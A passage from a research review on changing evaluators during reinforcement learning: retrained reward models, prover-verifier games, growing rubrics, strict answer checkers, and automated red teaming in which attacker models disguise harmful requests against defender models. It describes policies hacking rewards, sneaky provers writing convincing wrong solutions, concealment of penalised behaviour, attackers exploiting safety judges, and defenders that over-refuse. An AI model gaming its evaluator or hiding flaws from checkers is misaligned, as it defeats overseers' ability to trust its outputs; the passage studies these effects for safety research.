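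*FinPercep-RM* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2025), a study of image enlargement, comes closer to that test. It trained generators to turn small, degraded photographs into large, sharp ones. The usual reward is a single quality score from CLIP-IQA, a model that is poor at detecting small local defects. Generators trained with it got higher CLIP-IQA scores but produced local distortions and an unrealistic, painted look. The paper's reward model therefore also maps where the defects are and uses that map to calculate its overall score.

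The more detailed reward was harder to learn from because small local penalties made it swing during training, and the generator had trouble converging. Liu and colleagues therefore began with the simple score, then added the part that maps defects and enlarged it in stages, training the generator with each stage in turn. The table shows results for one generator on 250 real photographs. MUSIQ and MANIQA are automatic quality scores that were not used as the reward in these runs, and higher is better for both.

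| Reward during training | MUSIQ | MANIQA |
|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 71.83 | 0.632 |
| Simple score only | 70.46 | 0.615 |
| Detailed reward from the start | 71.98 | 0.645 |
| Full-size reward model, with the defect training phased in | 72.84 | 0.648 |
| Reward model enlarged in stages | 73.46 | 0.658 |

The simple score made the generator worse when it was the only reward, but starting with it and then moving to a stricter reward gave the best result, better than being strict from the start. The policy carried over from stage to stage here. A lenient evaluator can apparently be a useful first stage if training moves on from it early enough.

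This is the best evidence for a curriculum among these studies, but Liu and colleagues do not report how much results vary between runs, so a difference of 1.5 points on MUSIQ is hard to interpret. They also did not test mixing or reordering the stages. The staged reward model may have become a better evaluator than the one in the unstaged run because its training took a different course. People judged the full method's pictures more realistic than the original generator's 78.9% of the time, but they did not compare the staged and unstaged versions.

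### Updating both models at every step

With four long rounds, a policy has plenty of time to exploit each reward model. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) instead updated the reward model at every training step. It used maths problems with known answers, where a simple program can compare the policy's final answer with the right one. The program, Math-Verify, is strict about format. On a benchmark, 96% of the answers it accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63% of the correct answers. A reward model can recognise correct answers in unusual formats, but a policy can learn to write wrong answers that the reward model scores highly.

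Cooper combines a rule-based checker, Math-Verify, with a reward model that it trains alongside the policy. At each step, the policy writes 16 answers to a problem, the reward model scores them using the known answer as a reference, and GRPO updates the policy. Cooper then picks one answer that Math-Verify accepts and has another language model rewrite it to reach a wrong result. It trains the reward model to score the original above the rewritten version. The two share much of their wording and layout, so the reward model has to distinguish them by whether the answer is right.

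The table gives average accuracy over five maths benchmarks for two small models:

| Reward | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Llama 3.2, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Math-Verify alone | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Fixed reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Cooper | 58.0% | 42.7% |

(For Qwen with the fixed reward model, Hong and colleagues print an average of 38.9%, but their five scores average 29.2%.)

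With the fixed reward model, Qwen's accuracy on one benchmark began to collapse after about 120 steps, just as its training reward jumped to nearly 1. With Cooper, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept improving. Unlike the carried-over policies in Wolf and colleagues' experiment, this policy never restarted. One explanation is that the reward model changed before the policy had exploited it much, though the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

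The reward model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark was 89.4% before reinforcement learning and stayed around 89.7% during it. Cooper therefore corrected errors on the answers the policy was writing at the time, which were rare in the benchmark, without making the evaluator much better in general. The fixed reward model also had 89.4% accuracy and still led to the collapse, so a high score on a fixed benchmark is poor evidence that an evaluator can withstand training.

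The gain over Math-Verify alone was only about half a point for each model, which could be chance. So Cooper mainly made a reward model safe to use on problems where Math-Verify, a simple program, already did almost as well. Cooper also depends on Math-Verify to choose its examples, so it can't yet help with essays or advice. The results also don't show that the policy needed a changing evaluator. Hong and colleagues could have tested this by freezing Cooper's final reward model and training a new policy with it from the beginning.

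### Policies that try to fool the verifier

The reward models discussed so far learned from mistakes that policies made while trying to score well. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) also trained a policy to make convincing mistakes on purpose. A large language model, the prover, wrote solutions to school-level maths problems with known answers. It earned reward for correct and convincing solutions when its role was "helpful", and for wrong and convincing ones when its role was "sneaky". A smaller model, the verifier, judged how convincing the solutions were.

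Each round began with training a verifier to rank correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its examples came from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds, with the total number held constant across rounds. The prover then trained with this verifier. Both models restarted from their initial weights every round, so only the mixture of examples changed between rounds. As in Wolf and colleagues' best version, the final prover never trained with the earlier verifiers.

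To test the verifiers, Kirchner and colleagues trained separate sneaky provers against each one under three different reward rules, much like training a new attacker against a finished Go program. These provers needed more and more steps to fool the verifier as the rounds went on. When the verifier's original training had used a hundredth as much computation as the prover's, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps after the first round. When it had used a thousandth, two of the three attacks kept succeeding until the last of the five rounds. These results involve some selection, because the researchers had chosen the mixture of old and new examples partly by whether the smaller verifier became more robust.

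When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computation, training was unstable and produced weak provers. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier so similar to itself, but they can't rule out poor training settings as the cause.

The verifier also had to learn from the right kind of mistakes. Under a different reward rule, which put an answer's correctness ahead of how convincing it was, the number of steps needed to fool the verifier fell between the second and fourth rounds. The researchers think the helpful and sneaky provers had drifted into different writing styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning much about mathematics. Cooper's rewritten answers make this shortcut harder to use.

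As a held-out test, human contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. Over the rounds, they became more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions. By the end they judged these as accurately as they had judged the original model's, although the helpful prover solved many more problems. They became less accurate on the sneaky prover's solutions, which suggests that the mistakes that got past later verifiers were also harder for people to spot, but this result came from a pilot study with design flaws.

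A simpler version left out the two roles and rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier. In later rounds, the prover usually took longer to overoptimise, so these verifiers became more robust too. But the contractors became no better at judging the prover's solutions. Although that result also comes from a flawed pilot, it is a reason not to assume that a policy trained with a tougher evaluator will be easier for people to check.

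### Shared blind spots

Retraining could leave a policy and its evaluator with the shared blind spots that Wang and colleagues warn of in their survey of reward hacking. In the essay judge example, suppose that every essay contains invented percentages by the sixth week. People now compare pairs in which both essays have them, so the reward model can't learn from these comparisons that invented percentages are bad. The policy keeps using them, and the next round of comparisons has the same gap. Comparisons from earlier weeks, when only some essays had invented percentages, would still contain the missing information, which is a reason to pool old data with new.

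The survey cites Wolf and colleagues in support of the warning, but their results are mostly evidence against it. The gap between the reward model's average score and the true reward shrank over the four rounds. However, when they compared the full distributions of scores rather than the averages, the mismatch grew again at high divergences in every round.

Their experiment was also favourable to retraining, because the new labels in every round came from the model that defined the truth, so they were correct by definition. Human labels can be wrong, as in Gao and colleagues' example of a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball when it wasn't. People watching from the same angle would have approved it again in the next round. New human labels can correct a reward model's errors in predicting what people prefer, but not mistakes that people keep making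 themselves.

Problems with checkable answers avoid this weakness, and both Cooper and the prover-verifier games depend on them. But checking only the final answer leaves the rest of the solution unchecked. When Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover only for correct answers, it solved more problems than the helpful prover, but its solutions became so strange that contractors struggled to judge them, and late in training many were unintelligible. Penalising behaviour that an evaluator detects can also teach a policy to conceal that behaviour.

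Retraining can also make the evaluator less accurate, and a ground-truth anchor guards against this. Liu and colleagues used one at each stage of training, penalising the reward model if its scores for a fixed set of undamaged photographs moved away from the original CLIP-IQA scores. Without this penalty, the scores could have drifted between stages and become impossible to compare.

But a fixed benchmark can only reveal errors on the examples it contains. Cooper's fixed reward model would still have passed such a check when its policy collapsed, since neither the model nor the benchmark had changed. To catch that failure, a developer would also have to label a fresh sample of the current policy's answers, preferably those the reward model scores highest.

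## What happens when criteria are added or tightened during training?

Unlike a retrained reward model, a rubric lets the developer read every criterion and decide when to add it. Motwani and colleagues did this with short stories, expanding the rubric from 1 criterion to 13 while training a 4-billion-parameter model.

### Adding one criterion at a time

Motwani and colleagues began with a single criterion, whether the story did what the prompt asked. Later criteria moved from basics such as a coherent plot to finer points of style. Originality came last, so that the model wouldn't pursue novelty at the expense of coherence. With half the weight always on the newest criterion, the first four have these weights:

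| Criterion | Steps 0–99 | 100–199 | 200–299 | 300–399 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the prompt | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Coherent plot | | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Believable characters | | | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Tension | | | | 1/2 |

When originality arrives at step 1,200, each of the twelve older criteria has a weight of 1/24.

The judge, a frozen copy of the starting model, compares stories instead of scoring each one separately. The policy writes eight stories for each prompt, and a story's reward on a criterion is the share of the other seven that it beats. Suppose that at step 300 one story beats six of the others on tension but only three on each older criterion. Its reward is ½ × 6/7 + ½ × 3/7, or 0.64. A story that beats three on tension and six on each older criterion also gets 0.64. If every criterion had equal weight, the second story would score higher, 0.75 to 0.54.

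Comparing stories with each other keeps the rewards spread out because they can't all win, whereas a judge that gives all eight stories full marks provides no learning signal. But with comparisons, the average reward stays at one half however good the stories become, so the training score can't show whether the model is improving. The judge also has to pick winners when the differences are too small for it to detect.

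Motwani and colleagues work out how much a policy can learn from such a judge. Take two stories for the same prompt and keep the one that the judge prefers. On average, this improves quality by

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,|\Delta|\,(q-\tfrac12)\,\big]$$

where |Δ| is the difference in true quality between the stories and *q* is the judge's chance of picking the better one. If the stories differ by 10 points and the judge is right 60% of the time, the gain is 1 point. In an idealised version of training, a small enough step improves the policy in proportion to this gain. Progress stops when the stories are all equally good or the judge can't tell them apart. If the policy has learned to exploit the judge's errors so well that the judge is right only 45% of the time, quality falls.

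### How long one criterion stays useful

To decide how often to add a criterion, Motwani and colleagues trained separate models on one criterion each for 200 steps. The models kept improving on their own criterion, but the overall quality of their stories peaked near step 100 and then declined. This is the overoptimisation curve again, with a single criterion such as plot coherence used as a proxy for story quality. The researchers therefore added a criterion every 100 steps.

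That is good evidence against training on a single criterion for more than about 100 steps, but weaker evidence about the pace later on, when older criteria still carry half the weight and may slow the decline. The peak is also an average over several criteria, some of which may stay useful longer than others.

The main baseline model had the whole rubric from the start and a judge that gave absolute scores. Its training reward rose almost to the maximum, but its stories became more repetitive, and some contained stray symbols mid-sentence. On FictionBench, where GPT-5.2 compares pairs of stories, it beat the starting model 57.5% of the time, compared with 73.9% for the model trained with the growing rubric. Averages over five training runs show a similar gap. Poor tuning is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers tried nine learning rates for the static rubric and only two for the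 growing one.

### Which part of the method helped?

The two models differed in judging method as well as schedule, since one judge gave scores and the other compared stories. Motwani and colleagues also trained versions that changed the schedule and the judging method separately. The table includes two other story benchmarks. Creative Writing results, like those for FictionBench, are wins against the starting model. LechMazur results are average scores, and the starting model averaged 77.0.

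| Training | FictionBench | Creative Writing | LechMazur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static rubric, scores | 57.5% | 61.1% | 80.3 |
| Static rubric, scores, random criteria dropped | 65.7% | 55.4% | 80.9 |
| Static rubric, comparisons | 69.6% | 68.2% | 82.0 |
| Growing rubric, scores | 55.7% | 61.4% | 79.6 |
| Growing rubric, comparisons, no extra weight on the newest | 72.1% | 66.1% | 81.4 |
| Growing rubric, comparisons (full method) | 73.9% | 69.3% | 80.9 |
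| Full method, random order 1 | 73.9% | 51.4% | 80.9 |
| Full method, random order 2 | 79.6% | 62.1% | 80.2 |
| Full method, random order 3 | 81.0% | 72.1% | 80.2 |

Most of the gain came from having the judge compare stories instead of scoring them. With a static rubric, that switch added 12.1 points on FictionBench. Growing the rubric as well added another 4.3 there and 1.1 on Creative Writing, but lowered the LechMazur score by 1.1. When the judge gave scores, growing the rubric hardly helped on any of the three benchmarks.

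The planned order has no clear advantage. All three random orders matched or beat it on FictionBench, and two of the three did worse on Creative Writing. Creative Writing's own rating system ranks the three random orders in the reverse of their ranking by win rate. Each FictionBench run compares only 40 pairs of stories, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. The first random order has the same FictionBench and LechMazur results as the planned one, which may be a copying error.

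Motwani and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from a changing target that concentrates on one criterion at a time. Their results support the value of changing the target more strongly than the value of concentrating on one criterion. Removing the extra weight on the newest criterion lowered the FictionBench score by only 1.8 points and improved the LechMazur score. Dropping criteria at random, which changes the target in no particular order, helped on two of the three benchmarks.

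A changing target may also keep the stories varied. With comparisons and a static rubric, entropy, which measures how unpredictable the model's word choices are, fell to 83% of its starting level within 300 steps. With the growing rubric, it was still at 93% at the end of training. More varied stories give the judge more to choose between, which could explain why the growing rubric kept helping after 1,000 steps.

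But the gain might also come from judging each criterion separately, since a single verdict on a whole rubric mixes the criteria together. Motwani and colleagues calculate that when a comparison is close, a verdict on *K* equally weighted criteria carries about 1/*K*² as much information about any one of them as a comparison on that criterion alone, or 1/169 for 13 criteria. Separate judging requires many judgements, 364 per prompt for 28 pairs of stories and 13 criteria. A fairer control would use all 13 criteria from the first step and judge each one separately. Another could keep the complete rubric throughout and move the extra weight from one criterion to the next.

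Three annotators preferred the trained model's stories 70.5% of the time, but they compared them only with the starting model's, so their preferences can't settle the question. Automatic judges also don't all show a large improvement. Claude 4.5 Opus chose the trained model's stories in 59.2% of pairs on Creative Writing, but when it scored each story alone, they averaged 40.0, slightly below the starting model's 40.8.

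On health questions, the schedule mattered more. Motwani and colleagues used 13 general criteria, such as factual accuracy and avoiding harmful advice, and added one every 50 steps. The table shows gains over the starting model on HealthBench, a set of health conversations, each with its own grading criteria. The consensus version uses only criteria that several medical professionals approved.

| Training | Full HealthBench | Consensus |
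|---|---|---|
| Static general rubric, scores | +8.26% | +7.53% |
| Static rubric written for each question | +13.52% | +10.52% |
| Growing general rubric, scores | +13.40% | +23.87% |
| Growing general rubric, comparisons | +14.60% | +25.38% |

On health questions, the growing rubric produced most of the gain without comparisons. Motwani and colleagues suggest that this is because health criteria are easier to check than literary ones, so absolute scores are already reliable. A judge can tell whether an answer lists a drug's side effects more easily than whether a plot is gripping. The researchers chose the order of the criteria for no particular reason and did not test other orders on health questions, so the result supports adding criteria in stages but does not show that easier ones should come first. HealthBench is also a less independent test than the story benchmarks, because they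 took some of the training criteria from its rubrics.

### A strict checker from the first step

None of these experiments shows that the evaluator should start out lenient. In a study of maths training, *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a lenient start can do harm if the leniency gives the model a loophole. They used two automatic checkers. Maths models usually use a formatting command to put their final answer in a box. The default checker read the boxed answer, or the last number in the text if there was no box. The strict checker accepted only boxed answers.

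With the default checker, a correct answer earned the same reward with or without a box, and some models gradually stopped using boxes. Singh and colleagues called this *drift* and counted an evaluation as drifted when the default checker's accuracy was more than 10 points above the strict checker's. For example, if 60 of 100 answers end with the right number but only 45 of those are boxed, the gap is 15 points and the evaluation counts as drifted. The model may be as good at maths as before, but a program that looks for the box will miss many of its answers.

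They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the hardest problems in a standard maths collection, using twelve random seeds with each checker. They evaluated each run 17 times, or 204 times per checker. Drift appeared in 16 evaluations with the default checker and in none with the strict one. Final accuracy, measured with the default checker for both, was 0.8 points higher after strict training (95% interval −1.9 to +3.6), so preventing drift caused no detectable loss of accuracy.

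The difference looks much larger when measured with the strict checker, at 63.1% against 52.0%. But two seeds whose default runs had drifted account for nearly all of it, with gaps of 63 and 55 points. For the other ten seeds, the gap was between −2 and +8 points.

Drift was also common when a smaller Qwen model, with 0.6 billion parameters, trained for longer or learned faster:

| Training | Drifted, default checker | Drifted, strict checker |
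|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, hardest problems | 16 of 204 | 0 of 204 |
| 0.6 billion, twice the usual length | 33 of 396 | 0 of 792 |
| 0.6 billion, twice the learning rate | 49 of 408 | 0 of 408 |

In the longer runs, strict training even raised accuracy under the default checker, by 2.3 points on the twelve seeds that had both versions.

Using the strict checker from the start worked here because some answers still passed. In the hardest case, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters solved 14.7% of problems under the default checker before training and 7.5% under the strict one. After it trained with the strict checker from the start, its accuracy under the default checker rose to 26.1%. About 62% of its groups of eight answers contained both passes and failures, so GRPO still had ample training signal.

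Singh and colleagues did not test a checker that became strict partway through training. Such a switch could come too late. If the policy boxes only one answer in 1,000 by then, fewer than 1% of its groups of eight contain a boxed answer. The strict checker would fail every answer in nearly every group, providing almost no signal for relearning to box answers. A developer who knows about a loophole should close it before training, provided the policy can already pass the stricter test some of the time.

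### Rubrics that a model rewrites during training

Developers can't close loopholes they haven't thought of, so several methods have a language model write new criteria after seeing the policy's latest answers. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) did this for a model that searches the web and writes long reports with citations.

Before training, a language model turned search results for each question into an initial rubric, which stayed in use throughout. At every training step, another model read the policy's latest answers to a question and proposed more criteria. These included positive criteria, which rewarded strengths or new facts that some answers had and the rubric didn't yet cover, and negative criteria, which penalised bad habits. For example, a negative criterion could penalise copying passages word for word to make citations look accurate.

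To keep the list short, the method drops new criteria on which all the answers score the same and keeps those whose scores have the largest standard deviation. Among pass/fail criteria, those that half the answers meet rank highest. As the policy masters a criterion, that criterion drops out, and one that is harder for the current policy can replace it.

This rule keeps the learning signal strong, but it ranks a trivial criterion that splits the answers evenly above a vital one that nearly all of them meet. If a criterion against copying disappears because the policy has stopped copying, nothing penalises renewed copying until the model proposes that criterion again. Motwani and colleagues' growing rubric avoids this problem because it keeps every old criterion.

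Training with only the first rubric, without the evolving criteria, lowered the average score on three benchmarks by up to 2 points, and the gap widened as training went on. Improving the first rubric made about as much difference. In shorter runs without evolving criteria, training raised the average over four benchmarks from 54.7 to 54.8 with one general rubric for all questions, to 55.6 with criteria that a language model wrote from memory, and to 56.7 with criteria based on a web search.

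The evaluator didn't need to be a stronger model. Shao and colleagues replaced the GPT models that wrote and applied the criteria with Qwen3-8B, the same model they had built the policy from. After 1,000 steps, the policy's average score was 58.3, compared with 59.6 for the GPT version and 53.9 before reinforcement learning. In the Qwen version, the model that wrote new criteria saw only the policy's final answers, not the searches behind them.

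*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) finds new criteria by comparing the current policy's answers with those of a reference policy, and reports gains of up to 8% over static rubrics. Neither this result nor the one for DR Tulu shows that criteria have to be added gradually. A developer could test this by giving a new policy all the criteria written during one run, starting from its first step. If that policy did as well, the gain would come from a better rubric rather than from adding criteria gradually.

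*EvoRubrics* (2026) argues most directly for a curriculum, claiming that a static rubric is too strict for an untrained policy and too easy for a trained one, and that writing criteria at each step produces an "auto-curriculum". *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) similarly coordinates updates to the policy and the rubric according to how much the rewards still distinguish between answers. Both address a real problem, but new criteria can spread the scores out again without being harder or better than the old ones.

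*RARE* (2026), which trains models to write video scripts, tests the quality of the new rubric more directly in a small experiment. For each of three types of video, the researchers made two copies of the policy from just before the first revision of a shared rubric. They trained one copy with the original rubric and the other with the revised one, keeping both rubrics fixed for 20 steps. The copies trained with the revised rubric wrote better scripts according to separate, fixed measures.

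Both copies started from the same policy, so their earlier training can't explain the difference. The revised rubric seems to have been a better evaluator for that policy. However, only one copy in each pair switched rubrics, so the switch itself might have helped. Training a third copy with a different rubric about as good as the original would test that. The experiment also doesn't show whether the revised rubric would have been better from the beginning.

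### Competing with earlier habits

The standard can also rise while the criteria stay the same, if the policy has to beat stronger competitors. *MetaStrategy* does this for the homepage of the shopping site Taobao. Its policy chooses settings for a program that ranks products and videos, and a learned evaluator compares the resulting list with lists from about ten other programs. After each round of training, the strategies the policy used most often become competitors too.

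Four of the settings control how much weight the ranking gives to clicks, visits to product pages, purchases and sales value. Each has five possible values, which makes 625 combinations. After ordinary reinforcement learning, a policy with 4 billion parameters chose the same combination for 76.8% of requests. When it also had to compete with its earlier strategies during training, its choices varied more across requests, and the most common combination made up only 41.2%.

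The researchers then tested both policies against the site's usual programs, without the added competitors. The evaluator chose the ordinary policy's list for 7.93% of requests and the self-competing policy's for 11.27%. But the ordinary policy's average score was 1.58% above a basic ranking program's, while the self-competing policy's was only 0.56% above it.

A policy that takes more risks can win more often despite a lower average score. Suppose the best competing list always scores 5. A policy that scores 4 on each of ten requests never wins, while one that scores 6 on three requests and 2 on the other seven wins three times with an average of 3.2. Taobao shows only the winning list, so the second policy is more useful to the site, and a bad list does little harm as long as the evaluator rejects it. If the policy had to work alone, the ordinary version might be the better choice.

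These scores come from the same kind of evaluator that supplied the training reward, so the policy may have found more varied ways to exploit it. A seven-day trial with millions of users provided a more independent test. Adding *MetaStrategy* to the site's programs increased clicks by 2.11% and the value of purchases by 2.83%, while the number of purchases didn't change significantly. But the trial used a smaller model, which had learned from two of the larger policies as well as from the evaluator's rewards. To find out whether self-competition made the policy better for shoppers, the site would have to run the ordinary and self-competing versions on separate groups of users.

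## Do language models become harder to attack when attackers improve during training?

Developers train chat models to refuse requests for help with serious harm, and some users try to get around this by disguising what they want. *Red teaming* means looking for requests that get past this training before users find them. In the automated version, one language model writes disguised requests, another learns to resist them, and the attacker then trains against the improved defender. Researchers usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer.

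A picture of a cat should still be labeled "cat" after an attack makes tiny changes to it, but a rewritten text request may no longer ask for anything harmful. Someone has to decide whether the request is still harmful and whether the answer does harm. Most studies leave both decisions to a third model, a safety judge. The defender therefore depends on two evaluators, the attacker and the judge, either of which can be poor.

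### People against a story filter

An early project used people as the attackers. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, built a system meant to add one sentence to a short story excerpt without injuring a character. One model wrote candidate sentences, and a classifier rejected those that seemed to contain an injury. Contractors, working unaided, then wrote injuries that the classifier missed. A language model paraphrased these successful examples, and contractors later wrote more with a software tool.

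Contractors took about twice as long to fool the classifier after it had trained on all three sets of attacks, 26 minutes instead of 13 with the tool and 44 instead of 20 without it. The researchers removed one ordinary example for every attack they added, so a larger dataset can't explain the improvement. The order of the attacks can't either, because they trained a new classifier after each round on everything collected so far, so the final one didn't learn from the attacks in stages.

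The attacks in this test were of the same kind as those in training. On ordinary story sentences, the original and final classifiers each missed 2 of 2,447 injuries, so the project didn't show that the filter had become more reliable in normal use. With so few misses, the test could hardly have detected an improvement. The researchers also attacked the classifiers and found more blatant failures than the contractors had, which suggests that the contractors' attacks didn't expose all of the classifiers' weaknesses.

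The filter rejected any sentence that it gave more than about a 0.2% chance of containing an injury, which meant rejecting about a quarter of harmless sentences. This did almost no damage to the stories because the system could write another sentence, whereas a chat model that refuses a harmless question leaves the user without an answer.

### Four rounds between two models

Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *MART*, replaced the human attackers with a language model. In each round, the attacker wrote variations on prompts that had worked before. The target model then trained on those of its own answers that two reward models rated as both safe and helpful. The table shows how often the safety reward model counted the target's answers as unsafe:

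| Prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts written by people | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| The attacker's new prompts | | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

The attacker kept up with the target for two rounds and then fell behind. By the fourth round, so few of its prompts worked that Ge and colleagues could not collect enough training data, so they stopped. This is the disengagement problem from simulated evolution, here caused by the target outpacing the attacker. The target's helpfulness also fell by 3–4% between the first and fourth rounds.

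The same reward model had chosen the training examples, so its scores are not a held-out test. Human raters saw a smaller improvement on the held-out prompts, but the share of answers they rated unsafe still fell by more than half, from 17.2% to 8.0%. The reward model flagged more answers than people did before training and fewer afterwards, which would be expected if the target had partly learned to satisfy the reward model.

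### One model in both roles

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had a single model play attacker and defender, and updated it in both roles at every training step. The attacker rewrites a plain request, either harmful or harmless, and the defender answers after seeing only the rewritten version. A judge called WildGuard then classifies whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the defender refused.

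The reward has one part for avoiding harmful answers and another for refusing only when appropriate. If each part is worth one point, the game pays:

| Request | Defender's response | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuses | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Answers harmlessly | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Answers harmfully | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Answers harmlessly | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refuses | 0 | 0 |

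If half the requests are harmful, a defender that refuses everything averages 1 point, while one that always tells the two kinds apart averages 2. The attacker gets an extra reward for keeping harmful requests harmful and harmless ones harmless. This keeps both kinds of request in training and gives the attacker a reason to make harmless requests look suspicious.

Liu and colleagues prove that if neither player can gain by changing strategy, the judge will rate the defender's answer to every possible prompt as safe. If it rated one answer unsafe, the attacker could send that prompt every time, and the defender would then gain by switching to refusing everything. The proof doesn't show that training ever reaches this point, and in Go it didn't. "Safe" also means only that the judge approves.

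### Did the moving attacker beat a fixed one?

For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained defenders with the same rewards on a fixed set of prompts. The most useful versions also trained on ordinary conversations, to preserve their general helpfulness. The table shows attack success rates for two of the five models:

| Test | Llama 8B, fixed | Llama 8B, self-play | Qwen 14B, fixed | Qwen 14B, self-play |
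|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, disguised requests | 25.9% | 21.4% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| WildGuardTest, disguised requests | 10.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| HarmBench, attacks made for other models | 13.7% | 14.4% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| DAN, a well-known family of attacks | 23.0% | 23.9% | 10.4% | 10.6% |

The Llama models come closest to an equal-compute comparison, because self-play took 3 hours 33 minutes and fixed training took 3 hours 35 minutes. On nine measures of resistance to harmful requests, self-play did better on two, the same on one and worse on six, mostly by small margins. With the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, self-play did better on seven of the nine, but Liu and colleagues give no training time for that model. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, self-play took 15% longer than fixed training and did better on only three.

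Self-play looks much stronger without the conversation training. In that setup, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen did better on all nine measures with self-play than with fixed training. But self-play also took about 45% longer and used 50% more examples, so some of the gain may come from the extra training.

The largest gains in the table are on WildJailbreak, which also supplied the training requests. Liu and colleagues trained on its plain requests and kept its disguised ones for testing. In self-play, the attacker rewrote half of the plain requests, while the fixed defender apparently saw all of them unchanged. Self-play may therefore have done better on disguised requests because the fixed defender had never trained on any. Including attacks in training could provide that benefit whether or not the attacker improves.

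The results are less vulnerable to another concern, that the defender learned to score well with WildGuard. When Liu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen with a different judge and ran the same tests, it improved further on 8 of 11 safety measures. A defender that had only learned one judge's quirks should have done worse.

Self-play also lowered the success rates of three automated attackers that adjust to the model under attack, and did so at every Qwen model size tested. Against the 14-billion-parameter model, one attacker's success rate fell from 21.8% to 10.8%, while another, which holds a conversation over several turns, still succeeded in 66% of cases, down from 76%. These tests compare self-play only with the original models, so they don't show whether a defender trained on fixed prompts would have resisted just as well.

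Two other studies froze an attacker, which is closer to the comparison we want. *From Strategy Search to Policy Learning* (2025) alternates between improving an attacker and a defender. When the attacker was frozen, attacks on the final defender succeeded 12.8% more often than with the complete system. If that is a relative increase, a success rate of 10% would become 11.3%, a modest difference. Most of the complete system's improvement came in the first two rounds, and it levelled off around the fourth.

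In *MAGIC* (2026), a defender trained against a frozen attacker also kept its rate of harmful answers low. The paper reports that training against a changing attacker had a different benefit, making the defender less likely to refuse harmless requests. Its explanation is that a capable, changing attacker stops the defender from winning by always refusing.

These comparisons provide some evidence that changing the attacker during training helps, but no evidence that any particular order of attacks is better. Testing the effect of order would require training a new defender on all the attacks from a co-evolution run, in shuffled order.

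### What a moving defender does to the attacker

A changing defender can also make the attacks more varied, because once it learns to resist one trick, the attacker has to look for others. Liu and colleagues compared attacks from an attacker trained against a frozen defender with attacks from self-play, sorting about 250 of each into 35 published categories. The most common category made up 86.3% of the attacks with the frozen defender and 29.8% with self-play.

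*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), which also compares attackers facing a changing defender with attackers facing a frozen one, gives a reason for caution about such comparisons. After two rounds, before the two setups had begun to differ, the runs already differed by 0.16 on its diversity measure. Some of the difference between any two attackers may therefore be chance, although a gap as large as the one between 86.3% and 29.8% is hard to attribute to chance alone.

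Using one model for both roles can also weaken the attacks. Liu and colleagues checked their models' attempts to write attacks and found that Llama had refused 25% of the time, while the Qwen models almost never refused. Llama's safety training had carried over into its role as attacker, so its defender faced a weaker opponent. This may help explain why Llama gained less from self-play than two of the three Qwen models did.

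### When the attack score rises but the attacks don't improve

An attacker's score can rise without the defender facing a harder opponent. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found such a case in *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution*. Their method, EvoSafety, alternates between training an attacker and a defender over four rounds. The defender is a small model that writes a one-sentence instruction, which goes in front of the user's prompt to help a larger, unchanged model decide how to respond.

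At first, the attacker's only reward was a safety judge's score for the larger model's answer, which was 0 for safe, ½ for controversial and 1 for unsafe. The reward kept rising during training, but the attacker had learned to exploit the judge rather than attack the larger model. Its prompts drifted away from the requests they were supposed to disguise. In one example, the original request was for someone's social security number. The attacker's version dropped that request entirely, yet the judge still gave it a high score.

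A defender trained against such an attacker could get better at avoiding the judge's false alarms while remaining just as vulnerable to real attacks. Its measured attack success rate would fall too, so both sides would seem to be improving. Zhang and colleagues now give the attacker no reward unless its prompt stays close enough in meaning to the original request:

$$R_A=\mathbb{1}[\mathrm{sim}(a,r)>\tau]\cdot R_{\text{judge}}$$

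Here *r* is the original request, *a* is the attacker's version, and sim measures their similarity. The first factor is 1 if the similarity is above a threshold τ and 0 otherwise. Checking this before the larger model answers also saves computation. But the check adds another automatic measure that an attacker might learn to exploit, and requests with similar wording can have different purposes.

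*CHASE* (2026) reports that the raw attack success rate rose from 0.51 to 0.76 over three rounds, even though the defender was getting stronger. Over the same rounds, successful attacks became less convincing, with their average rating falling from 4.79 to 2.38 out of 5, and a second measure of the attacker's success fell from 0.47 to 0.22. A developer who looked only at the raw rate would have concluded that the attacker was winning.

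A nearly flat score can be just as misleading. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) trained attackers and defenders together for language models that use tools, then tested different stages against one another:

| | Original defender | Final defender |
|---|---|---|
| Starting attacker | 55.81% | |
| Final attacker | 92.59% | 49.82% |

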